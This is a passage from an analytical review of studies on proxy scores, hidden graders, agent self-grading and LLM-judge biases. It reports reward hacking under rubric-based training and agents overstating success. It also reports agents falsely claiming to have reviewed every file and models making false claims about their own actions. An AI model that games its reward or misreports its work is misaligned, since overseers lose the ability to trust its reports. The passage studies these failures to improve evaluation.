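Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion grows as coverage falls, but this does not follow from Proposition 1. With 100 equally valuable qualities and the other numbers as in the example, the user loses 17% of the achievable value if 50 are scored, but only 7% if one is scored, because returns diminish as more effort goes into a single quality. If none is scored, all the weights shrink equally and there is no loss, which resembles the builder's fixed wage.

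They also argue that one overall judgement could not solve the problem, because a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. But total value is itself a single number, so a score that gave every quality its proper weight would distort nothing. The difficulty is finding a judge whose overall score responds to all of them.

### Evidence from training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the prediction. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions, using rubric scores from another model as the reward. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale,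 completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking whether statements were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. The fall was relative to the model's own starting point, a stronger result than Proposition 1 predicts. But all the judges were language models, and each configuration was trained only once.

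Those rubrics partly covered correctness, so giving a dimension low weight can do some of the same damage as omitting it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the total rubric score rises while the model gets worse on dimensions that few criteria cover. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how they combined into a score. When the score was a weighted sum, the model learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Its answers covered more of the rubric but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria held out of training. Requiring answers to meet groups of criteria jointly made them more appropriate without reducing coverage.

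In a parallel case from code, *Beyond Passing Tests* re-tested a technique in which a model repeatedly fixes the issues that an automatic code analyser reports. The analyser's own issue count was the only measure on which the technique clearly beat generating several versions and picking one, and an LLM judge rated its code lower for every model. Most studies on improving model-written code could not have detected such a trade-off, since only 70 of the 628 in the review measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

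### When the omitted quality holds up

All these models assume that the score influences what the agent does. If the import agent runs the forty tests once, reports the result and nobody acts on it, the agent has no reason to shift its effort toward what the tests measure. Effort shifts when developers train on the score, when a system keeps the best-scoring of several drafts, or when the agent revises its work until the score is high enough. This influence is most direct when a model's own grades become its reward.

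Even in training, the effect depends on where the model starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual method of training language models on rewards. It proves that over a limited period of training, a wrong reward has a negligible effect if it applies only to outputs that the model almost never produces at the start. A model that hardly ever writes badly organised code may therefore lose little when the reward ignores organisation. Some errors even help, because giving a mediocre answer a lower reward than it deserves can stop training from getting stuck on it. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt, though experiments with real language models showed related effects.

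Theorem 1 also requires that the agent can always raise the proxy by improving an attribute it contains. The forty tests do not meet this condition, because a module that passes all of them cannot score any higher. Suppose the first quality in the worked example cannot exceed 7.07. The agent reaches that level with 50 units of effort. Because the second quality still has a weight of 0.2, the agent spends the other 50 on it, and the user loses nothing. An agent with λ = 1 would have no reason of its own to spend the remaining effort on the second quality, but like the builder on a fixed wage, it would also have no reason to refuse if the company asked for tidier code.

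A more capable agent has a larger budget of effort. In the worked example, without the ceiling, a budget of 144 brings total value back to 14.14, but the second quality returns to 7.07 only at a budget of 1,300. At both budgets, total value is still 17% below what that budget could have achieved. Proposition 1 is about this shortfall, so it can hold even when unscored qualities improve from one model to the next.

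Some unmeasured qualities do seem to improve. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that maintainability and security rose with capability across thirteen current models, while the efficiency of the code did not. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared an earlier and a later model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek. The later models fixed more bugs, but on the bugs that both models in a family fixed, two code analysers found no significant difference in the quality of the fixes. This comparison covered only 71 shared tasks for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction, but it showed no sign of the steep decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

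Wang and Huang conjecture that greater capability eventually makes things worse, because a sufficiently capable agent would gain by spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They have only a partial argument for this.

The conclusion weakens most when work on the scored quality also improves the unscored one. If a quarter of the effort spent on the first quality also counts towards the second, the agent still spends its whole budget of 100 on the first, which reaches 10, while the second reaches 5. The total of 15 is less than 2% below the best achievable. If half the effort carries over, spending everything on the first quality is best for the user too. Wang and Huang say that such spillovers reduce the distortion without eliminating it, but in this second case they eliminate it.

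*Eat Your Precision* (2026) may show a real spillover to safety, which its training did not target. The training method rewards precision as well as coverage of the rubric. The resulting answers scored 1.67 points higher for safety on a seven-point scale than answers from a model trained on coverage alone. An LLM judge gave these scores, and the difference could partly reflect harm done by the coverage-only training, but the model trained on both also scored higher for safety than the untrained model.

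For code, the size of the spillover may depend on when the company scores the work. Tidy structure does little to help a first version pass its tests, but it may make later changes cheaper, as it did in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment. If the company scored the import agent on the total cost of a series of changes, the agent would have some incentive to keep the module tidy, even without a criterion for maintainability.

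## Experiments comparing self-grades with a hidden grader

The company could test the import agent's judgement by withholding twenty sample files. The agent writes the module, runs the forty tests and predicts how many of the withheld files the module will handle. The company then runs the module on those files and compares the result with the prediction. The twenty files are a *hidden grader*, a check that the agent cannot see or query and that the experimenter treats as the truth.

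If the agent predicts 19 and the module handles 12, the self-grade was too high. But the extra files test the same quality as the first forty, so the experiment only measures how well the agent predicts the module's performance on unseen cases. To test whether the agent can predict problems with a quality the tests never scored, the company would need a different hidden grader, such as a programmer who adds a column and records how long it takes.

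### People who could not see what they had missed

Psychologists made this kind of comparison with people long before anyone did so with agents. *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) describes a study in which Deanna Caputo and David Dunning had hundreds of students play the word game Boggle, search for an artist's name embedded in his paintings, and look for grammatical errors in a passage. The students then rated their own performance twice, first based on the answers they knew they had found, and again after the researchers told them which answers they had missed. The second ratings were far more accurate.

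A student who has found twenty words in a Boggle grid cannot tell from them whether the grid contained 25 words or 100. Students rated themselves more accurately once they had seen the answers they missed, so ignorance of the omissions probably explains much of the original error. Vanity is another possible reason for high self-ratings, but a student protecting their ego could have dismissed the missed answers too. However, showing people every answer they missed comes close to telling them their score, which weakens the evidence that ignorance caused the error.

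Boggle has a complete list of answers. Caputo and Dunning argued that the problem is worse for ill-defined tasks, such as designing an important building or composing a country song, because nobody can list all the alternatives. Writing a good import module is partly ill-defined, since the sample files have right answers but nobody can list every way the module could have been better.

### Predicting whether a patch works

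In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. Other agents, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success at different stages. They could read the code but not run it.

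| Model | True success | Predicted before the work | Predicted from the patch | Predicted when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The reviewers also had trouble telling working patches from failing ones. From a pair with one of each, GPT would rate the working patch higher about 58% of the time, Gemini 51% and Claude 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Predictions made before the work did slightly better, at 62%, 53% and 64% respectively. These differences are small enough to be chance, but seeing the finished patch did not clearly help.

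Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates, which could mean that they found real faults or just that they became more pessimistic about every patch. GPT's drop looks like general pessimism, because its estimates fell by about as much for working patches (11 points) as for failing ones (12). Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The larger drops for failing patches suggest that the instruction helped these two models tell failing patches from working ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

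In one case, a patch was meant to make a new identifier appear in a library catalogue's search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to find problems read further, noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the output, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Both reviewers used the same model and had the same files, so the first probably could have found the fault if it had looked.

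When the models agreed on a task's outcome, they were usually wrong. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, and only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs removed much of this false agreement. They were then unanimous on 44% of tasks and right on 38% of those.

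A preference for one's own work cannot explain the overconfidence, since Gemini rated GPT's patches even higher than its own. The models' inability to run code might explain part of it. The models are also about a year old, and a hundred tasks leave a lot of room for error in comparisons between methods. But the gaps of 34 to 55 points between predicted and actual success after reviewing a patch are too large for the small number of tasks to explain.

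### Agents that run their own checks

Agents that can run their work still miss many faults. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. They wanted to know whether an agent's solution was correct when the agent checked it, which the final score does not show.

Language models first read each log and marked the point where the agent had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with the true result.

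The ten agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, ranging from 48.92% to 71.52% across agents. When a check found no error, the solution was correct 51.52% of the time.

Many of the solutions that passed were wrong, even though the checks also passed 90.25% of the correct ones, because most first solutions were wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are correct. At the average rates, about 27 of them pass the agent's check, and so do about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only half of the passing solutions are correct. If 80 of the 100 were correct, about 72 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones would pass, so 90% of the passing solutions would be correct. Passing the same check is therefore better evidence that a solution is correct when the agent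 is strong than when it is weak.

The agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. Even so, their work after the first solution raised the average success rate by 25.4 percentage points. Luo and colleagues also had a stronger model take over from a weaker one when it was time to check the work, then trained the weaker model on what the stronger one did next. This raised success rates by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points across three models, so training can at least partly correct the weakness, though better repairs could account for some of the gain.

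Both studies tested whether the work functioned as the task required. A patch that worked but was very hard to maintain would count as a success, and an agent that predicted success would count as well calibrated.

### Forecasts about unseen cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test of foresight. It is a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks that give agents between 4 and 18 hours each. The tasks include speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. Agents receive some cases to develop against, and a separate system scores the finished work on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times.

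On 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could use the same formula to score the same finished work on both the provided and hidden cases. Scores were 18 points higher on the provided cases. Some of this gap was deliberate. In two tasks, for example, the provided data came from different machines or regions than the hidden data. Without those two tasks, the gap was 12 points.

To test whether the models would predict this, the researchers showed each one the task instructions and the log of its own run after the run ended. In a single call, without tools, the model forecast its scores on the hidden and provided cases and gave a range that should contain the hidden-case score 80% of the time. In the prompt, the researchers mentioned the contrast between the two sets and asked for the main risk, which should have encouraged caution.

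All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. Their 80% ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs, and nearly all the ranges that missed it were too high. The models expected their scores to drop by only 5.5 points from the provided cases, which they had seen, to the hidden ones. On the 14 tasks where they forecast the provided score to within 5 points, they still underestimated the drop, expecting 7 points when it was 20.

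A forecast made afterwards from a log may not match what the agent believed when it submitted the work. But an audit found that 89% of the runs contained an estimate made during the run, and those estimates were 25 points too high on average, so asking afterwards does not seem to have created the optimism.

The agents were much better at comparing their own attempts than at judging how good each one was. Picking the attempt with the best score on the provided cases achieved about half the gain of picking the best attempt in hindsight, and picking by the models' own forecasts achieved 41% of that gain. Within a run, the version an agent submitted scored on average less than 2 points below its best version. An agent can thus know which of two designs is better while badly overestimating both.

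Cole and colleagues also tested whether more care would help. They gave new runs of the same models another hour to improve 192 finished pieces of work on two tasks. They did this twice for each piece, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to validate every change and keep the original if nothing was better. Agents resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs under the second instruction, compared with 3% under the neutral one, but the average score was no better. Of the 92 runs that made the work worse, 80 showed no drop in the score on the provided cases.

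The checks failed because they resembled the cases the agents already had. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to speed up a MicroPython interpreter, and it built shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured its progress on those same programs. In a drawing task, Gemini 4 Argon reconstructed both example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. In about half of all runs, the agent named a risk that its work would not generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the rest.

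These results all concern unseen cases. The same formula scores both sets, so a quality it omits cannot contribute to the 18-point gap.

### Requirements that the examples leave out

Hidden cases can also test parts of the task that the examples don't cover. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. When the task was to build an agent from scratch, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. Six hidden cases then tested the result, including on parts of the requirement missing from the examples. This is like asking for an import module that handles both new and corrected records, but supplying only files of new ones.

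In 11 runs, the builder finished development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases, but these deliveries averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The builders had the full requirement, so in principle they could have written tests for the parts the example cases left out. In eight of ten runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extended an existing agent, the final version violated a requirement on the hidden cases even though feedback on the example cases had pointed out a violation of that requirement.

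Wang and colleagues compared 42 final written reports from the building tasks with the builders' own logs and found false claims of completion in only six. Yet the average hidden score across all the building runs was 11.2. A report can be consistent with the logs even when the delivered agent does not do its job. A language model assigned the hidden scores using a rubric, so their exact values are less reliable than test results, but many of the delivered agents failed more basic checks, such as running without an error.

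### Business rules that nothing enforces

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) comes closer to testing an unscored dimension of quality. The researchers built a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. An agent running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete 20 scenarios by writing code that changed the company's records. In one scenario, it had to supply two customers with chairs on time and within budget while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%.

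Afterwards, a hidden program compared the database with the correct result. It scored whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked related records and followed the company's rules. The agent did well on simple scenarios and poorly on the hardest ones, but it "almost always reported success". Ivanov and colleagues don't say how often those reports were false.

They suggest that uneven feedback caused the overconfidence. If the agent used the wrong field name, its code failed with an error message. If it broke a company rule, the software usually accepted the change. One rule was to order only from American vendors. The database had a country field for each vendor, but the agent selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern". The code ran without errors, and the agent got no feedback that it had picked the wrong vendors.

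This feedback indicated whether the code ran, but gave almost no information about whether the result was right for the business. The import agent faced the same gap between function and maintainability, but Ivanov and colleagues put the business rules in the instructions. Their agent knew the rule on American vendors and had the data to check it, so it didn't fail because it was unable to see the relevant distinction.

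The explanation is plausible but untested. The same scenarios were also hard to reason about, and a model can make a mistake and report success for reasons unrelated to feedback. A direct test would add a warning whenever an order breaks a rule, leave everything else unchanged, and count false reports of success with and without the warning.

### Proofs that an agent can check

Self-grades can also be very accurate. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on proving 341 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. At the end of each run, the agent had to report whether it had proved the theorem. Of 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 matched the hidden grader, and the other ten falsely claimed success. Another 100 runs had no recorded report.

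The agents failed in 1,369 of the 3,069 runs, so frequent success alone does not explain why their reports were accurate. Even if all 100 missing reports came from failed runs, the agents correctly reported failure in at least 1,259 runs.

The obvious explanation is that the agents could check the criterion in full. They could run Lean on a proof and see whether it passed before reporting. The hidden grader ran Lean again and confirmed that the agent had not changed the theorem or added forbidden assumptions. The import agent would have been in the same position if it had started with all sixty files. It could then have reported test results for the last twenty instead of predicting them.

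But the experiment differs from the others in other ways too. Experts had already written each theorem in Lean, so the agents did not have to work out what the user wanted. They chose between "solved" and "unsolved", which is easier than forecasting a score out of 100. "Unsolved" was also a legitimate answer under the instructions, although the system usually prompted agents to keep trying if they gave up early. And most of the models were newer than those Kaddour and colleagues tested.

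In a smaller experiment with 72 theorems, Arnal and colleagues stopped the agents from running Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 4 theorems without Lean, compared with 43 or 44 with it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 1, compared with 36 to 38. This shows how much the agents relied on Lean to find proofs. Measuring Lean's effect on self-grades would require comparing the accuracy of the agents' reports with and without it. If agents without Lean still admitted nearly all their failures, the ability to check proofs could not be the main reason they admit them.

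### Not seeing a shortfall and not reporting it

An agent's self-grade can be inflated because the agent failed to notice that its work falls short, or because it had evidence of the shortfall but left it out of its report. Most hidden graders cannot distinguish between these causes because they score only the finished work.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) separated them with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. It asks agents to review every file in a collection, for example to audit the security of a billing service or vet a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they scoped the review. All the files together fit in each model's context window. The researchers used the log to tell which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

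Agents failed to cover at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in 152 of those runs, explicitly claimed a complete review in 409, and did not disclose the gap in 213. The reviews in the last two groups were misleading and made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while those that had covered every file missed 32.4%.

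Four of the models also took part in the Lean experiment, which allows a rough comparison of how they reported failure in each setting:

| Model | Failed proofs | Claimed as solved | Incomplete reviews | Misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 130 | 0 | 61 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 0 | 53 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 189 | 1 | 75 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 140 | 1 | 59 | 56 |

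Fable's zero is less certain than the others because 98 of its Lean runs had no recorded report. Still, models that almost never reported a failed proof as solved gave misleading accounts of most of their incomplete reviews. Because these are the same models, the difference cannot come from one study using more honest or more capable ones.

It also cannot come only from whether a full check was possible. To check its coverage, an agent only had to compare the list of files with the ones it had opened, which takes no skill at judging code or proofs. But nothing made the agent do this, whereas an agent working in Lean repeatedly sees the checker's verdict while trying to finish the proof. I would be cautious about assuming that agents grade themselves well whenever a criterion is checkable, because it may matter more whether a tool shows them the verdict.

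The format of the report may matter too, since an agent choosing between "solved" and "unsolved" has less room to stay silent than one writing a summary.

The experiment does not quite establish that the agents behind these misleading reports knew of a shortfall and left it out, although it looks that way. Smyth and colleagues compared the reports with the logs and made no claim about intent. An agent might write "I reviewed every file" without consulting its own record. Asking it afterwards to list the files it never opened would help settle this. If it listed them correctly, it would have known about them when it wrote the report, or at least could easily have checked.

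In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of *subagents*, helper agents that take on part of a job. Requiring them led to more complete reviews but did not make the reports on the remaining incomplete reviews more honest. Between 83% and 100% of those were misleading, depending on the model. The scenarios were designed to be demanding, so these rates do not apply to all agent work, though false reports also occur in real use.

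### When the self-grade sets the reward

No agent's self-grade determined its reward in these experiments. If it did, training would encourage the agent to inflate its grade. Suppose the import agent gives its module 6 out of 10, and training reinforces whatever earns a higher self-grade. A day of tidying might justify a 7, but writing "10" earns more reward and takes no work. Because the reward is the same whether or not the 10 is deserved, training favours the easier way to get it. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training makes highly rewarded outputs more common.

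Developers can remove this incentive by rewarding the accuracy of a self-grade instead of its height. For example, an agent could state a probability p that its patch works and pay a penalty equal to the squared difference between p and the outcome, with 1 for a working patch and 0 for a failing one. If 35% of patches work, as in GPT-5.2-Codex's case, stating the same p every time gives an average penalty of:

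0.35 × (1 − p)² + 0.65 × p²

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.23, when p is 0.35. It rises to 0.37 when p is 0.73, the average estimate from GPT's reviewers, and to 0.65 if the agent always claims certainty. An agent that says 35% for every patch still can't tell good patches from bad ones, but learning to distinguish them could lower its penalty further. But the method needs true outcomes, so it can only teach the agent to predict what the hidden grader measures.

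A related pressure may already affect how agents report their work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders in training see a convincing summary but not the work behind it, they may reward an honest admission of incomplete work less than a false claim. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI, which said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Three later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading about 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. It is impossible to say whether such training helped without comparing those models with versions that lacked it.

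### What the hidden grader leaves out

A gap between a self-grade and a hidden grader's verdict shows that the agent misjudged something the grader measures, but a match doesn't establish that the work is good, because both may omit the same quality. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that a proof can pass Lean without being well structured or maintainable enough for a shared library. On the 129 theorems that all nine models proved, Kimi K3's typical proof added 2.76 times as much code as the shortest proof of the same theorem. Length is only a crude sign of how hard a proof is to maintain, but the grader gave the short and long proofs the same verdict, and an accurate self-report would also be the same for both.

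By Mahran's lemma, comparing two such grades cannot reveal a difference in maintainability, however many theorems or models the experiment includes.

The hidden grader can also be wrong on the dimensions it measures. For example, some Terminal-Bench tests reject correct scripts that are saved in an unexpected place. An agent that rightly called such a script correct would look overconfident.

For most of these agents, the hidden grader still tested whether the work functioned, but on cases or requirements the agent had not tried. Only Ivanov and colleagues scored dimensions on which the agent got almost no feedback, and their rulebook had already listed the most important ones. In each experiment, someone had to think of the quality and build a way to measure it before the grades could be compared.

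The company could do this for maintainability by asking the agent to predict how long a programmer will need to add a column, then having a programmer add one. If the agent predicts an hour and the job takes three days, the company has found a serious error in the self-grade. But the experiment will miss a security hole in the module that nobody thought to look for. Caputo and Dunning conceded much the same about their own study, writing that there were bound to be improvements they could have made but could not identify.

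## Experiments that change one quality and watch the grade

Experiments with a hidden grader start from whatever work an agent produces, but an experimenter can also alter the work deliberately. If they make a module harder to change while keeping its behaviour the same, and its grade doesn't fall, the grade leaves out maintainability. The opposite test changes something that should not matter, such as the order in which a judge sees two modules. If the grade changes, it contains construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that it depends partly on something other than quality.

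Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) used both designs on LLM judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite answers to add faults in reasoning, facts or coherence, and they also made changes that should not affect the score. If a rewrite changes more than one thing, researchers can't tell which change moved the grade, so the team read a quarter of the faulty rewrites in each category and revised their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo until they were satisfied.

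### Order and length

The order of two answers affected older LLM judges much more than recent ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked seven judges to choose between pairs of answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers subtracted the rate of change on repeated prompts from the rate after a swap. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, changed 7% of its verdicts after a swap and 4% after a repeat, so the effect of order was about 3 percentage points. The effect was at most 6 points for the five judges from 2026, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

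They also padded answers with redundant sentences. Padding the better answer changed 13 to 20% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, while padding the worse answer changed only 1 to 4%. The judges penalised padding, which leads to a wrong verdict only when the better answer is padded, so testing only the worse answer would make them look indifferent to length. Whether the penalty is a fault is debatable, because the judges had instructions to ignore length, but many readers would also prefer the answer without the padding.

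Length bias varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges preferred padded answers (+0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference), a Claude judge preferred shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so the Claude judge was not just rewarding brevity. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias differently and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges, about a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023, though it tested only one rubric.

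*Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which every judge changed its scores for code after superficial edits, such as renamed variables or added comments. But a clear name or a useful comment can help a maintainer, so these edits are irrelevant to quality only if they leave the code equally easy to understand.

### Do models favour their own work because it is better?

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer confuses bias with quality, a criticism that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes of earlier studies. A model that writes better answers should pick them more often. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by keeping each answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a model placed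 its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models favoured their own answers, including these four:

| Judge | Places higher than other judges put its answers | Difference in score, out of 5 | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
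| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 beat nearly every rival in its own rankings. Much of that success looks deserved, because the panel as a whole also ranked it first 69.3% of the time. Qwen rarely ranked itself above a rival but still placed its own answers higher than other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them more than two places higher than they did. Some judges are stricter than others with every answer, so a judge can favor its own answers and still give them lower scores than other judges do.

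The effect was about the same without a rubric (1.26 places). The physicians' review was still incomplete, so there was no independent standard for judging whether each model overrated its own answers or the other judges underrated them.

Questions with known answers provide such a standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's own answer is seldom the wrong one. A model that answers correctly in 95% of such pairs and always picks itself will choose the right answer 95% of the time without ever recognising a mistake. Longer reasoning before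 the verdict made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

A model may choose its own wrong answer because it is bad at judging anyone's answer to a problem it failed, rather than because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often picked that answer too. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. Most of the models were small and old, so the percentage may differ for the models in the table.

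Shared style could explain part of the remaining self-preference. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose between two programs, only one of which had a docstring (a written description of what the code does). It chose the documented program 84% of the time when one of the two was its own, and 76% of the time when other models had written both. After the researchers standardised the programs' surface style, no judge significantly preferred its own programs. Familiar wording could also contribute, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found some self-preference among the outputs most predictable to the judge, mainly for code.

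A label alone can also change a grade. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the same work got an average of 4.92 when the label credited the judge and 4.50 when it credited another model. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small preference for texts whose filenames credited a person instead of a language model. Removing names before grading is therefore sensible, but it won't remove self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places.

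### Planted faults

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. The grader missed the same kind of fault in unaltered runs. In 9 of the 587 it accepted, the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the result that justified that decision.

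LLM judges deciding by majority vote caught 87% of the planted faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. As Mahran's join criterion implies, the weaker checker was worth adding because it caught faults that the judges missed.

Severe damage can also barely change a score. In an experiment from *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), researchers added an extra bracket to AI-written programs, which stopped them from running. An LLM judge accepted 84.0% of the programs when none had the bracket and 69.2% when 60% of them did. If the judge accepted intact programs at the same rate in both cases, it accepted roughly 59% of the broken ones.

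The summary score showed little of this drop. It counted a problem as solved if the judge accepted any of 32 attempts, and it fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. When every program was broken, the judge's score was still 91.9%, while scoring by running the programs gave 0%.

Maintainability requires a different test, in which the code still works. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) measured how well judges' scores separated different kinds of program, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. One judging method reached 35 to 40% when separating working programs from broken ones. Judges reached only 5 to 15% when separating high-quality programs from mediocre ones that also worked, and conventional rule-based measures did better.

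### Planted omissions

Missing material is harder to notice than added material. *AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy. Models found inserted text with 86.2 to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the type of document, but their accuracy was 56.9% lower on average for removed text. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost accuracy.

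Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one flawed note that either left out a fact or contained added or altered content. The judge had the transcript of the consultation but no complete note for comparison. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing gives 50%. A judge from their own production system scored 52% on omissions.

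### Asking about the quality directly

When damaging one quality of the work doesn't lower the agent's grade, the experimenter can ask the agent to grade that quality alone. If this second grade falls, the agent can detect the damage but didn't count it in the first grade. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes similar cases, in which models given a specific task omit safety-critical signals that they can otherwise report. If the second grade doesn't fall either, the agent may be unable to tell the damaged version from the undamaged one.

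A lower direct grade could also mean that the agent noticed the damage the first time but left it out of its verdict. The grades would look the same either way, so the experimenter also needs to read what the agent wrote while grading.

Naming a quality in a judge's instructions can also make the judge harsher without making it much better at telling good work from bad. Four of Fox and colleagues' judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and the other four also checked whether anything important was missing. With the added instruction, judges flagged 4.7 to 42.3% of incomplete notes, up from 1.0 to 9.6%. But they also flagged 5.7 to 32.1% of complete notes, up from 1.5 to 8.9%. In the paired test, the added instruction improved the judges' results by only about 5 points.

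It would be easy to conclude that the judges could not detect omissions, but Fox and colleagues then varied effort and the form of the question on a subset of the pairs:

| How the judge worked | Omission pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no extended reasoning | 57% |
| The same, with a list of facts to check | 63% |
| The same, with extended reasoning but no list | 67% |
| The same, with both | 70% |
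| A separate verdict on whether each fact is present | 79% |

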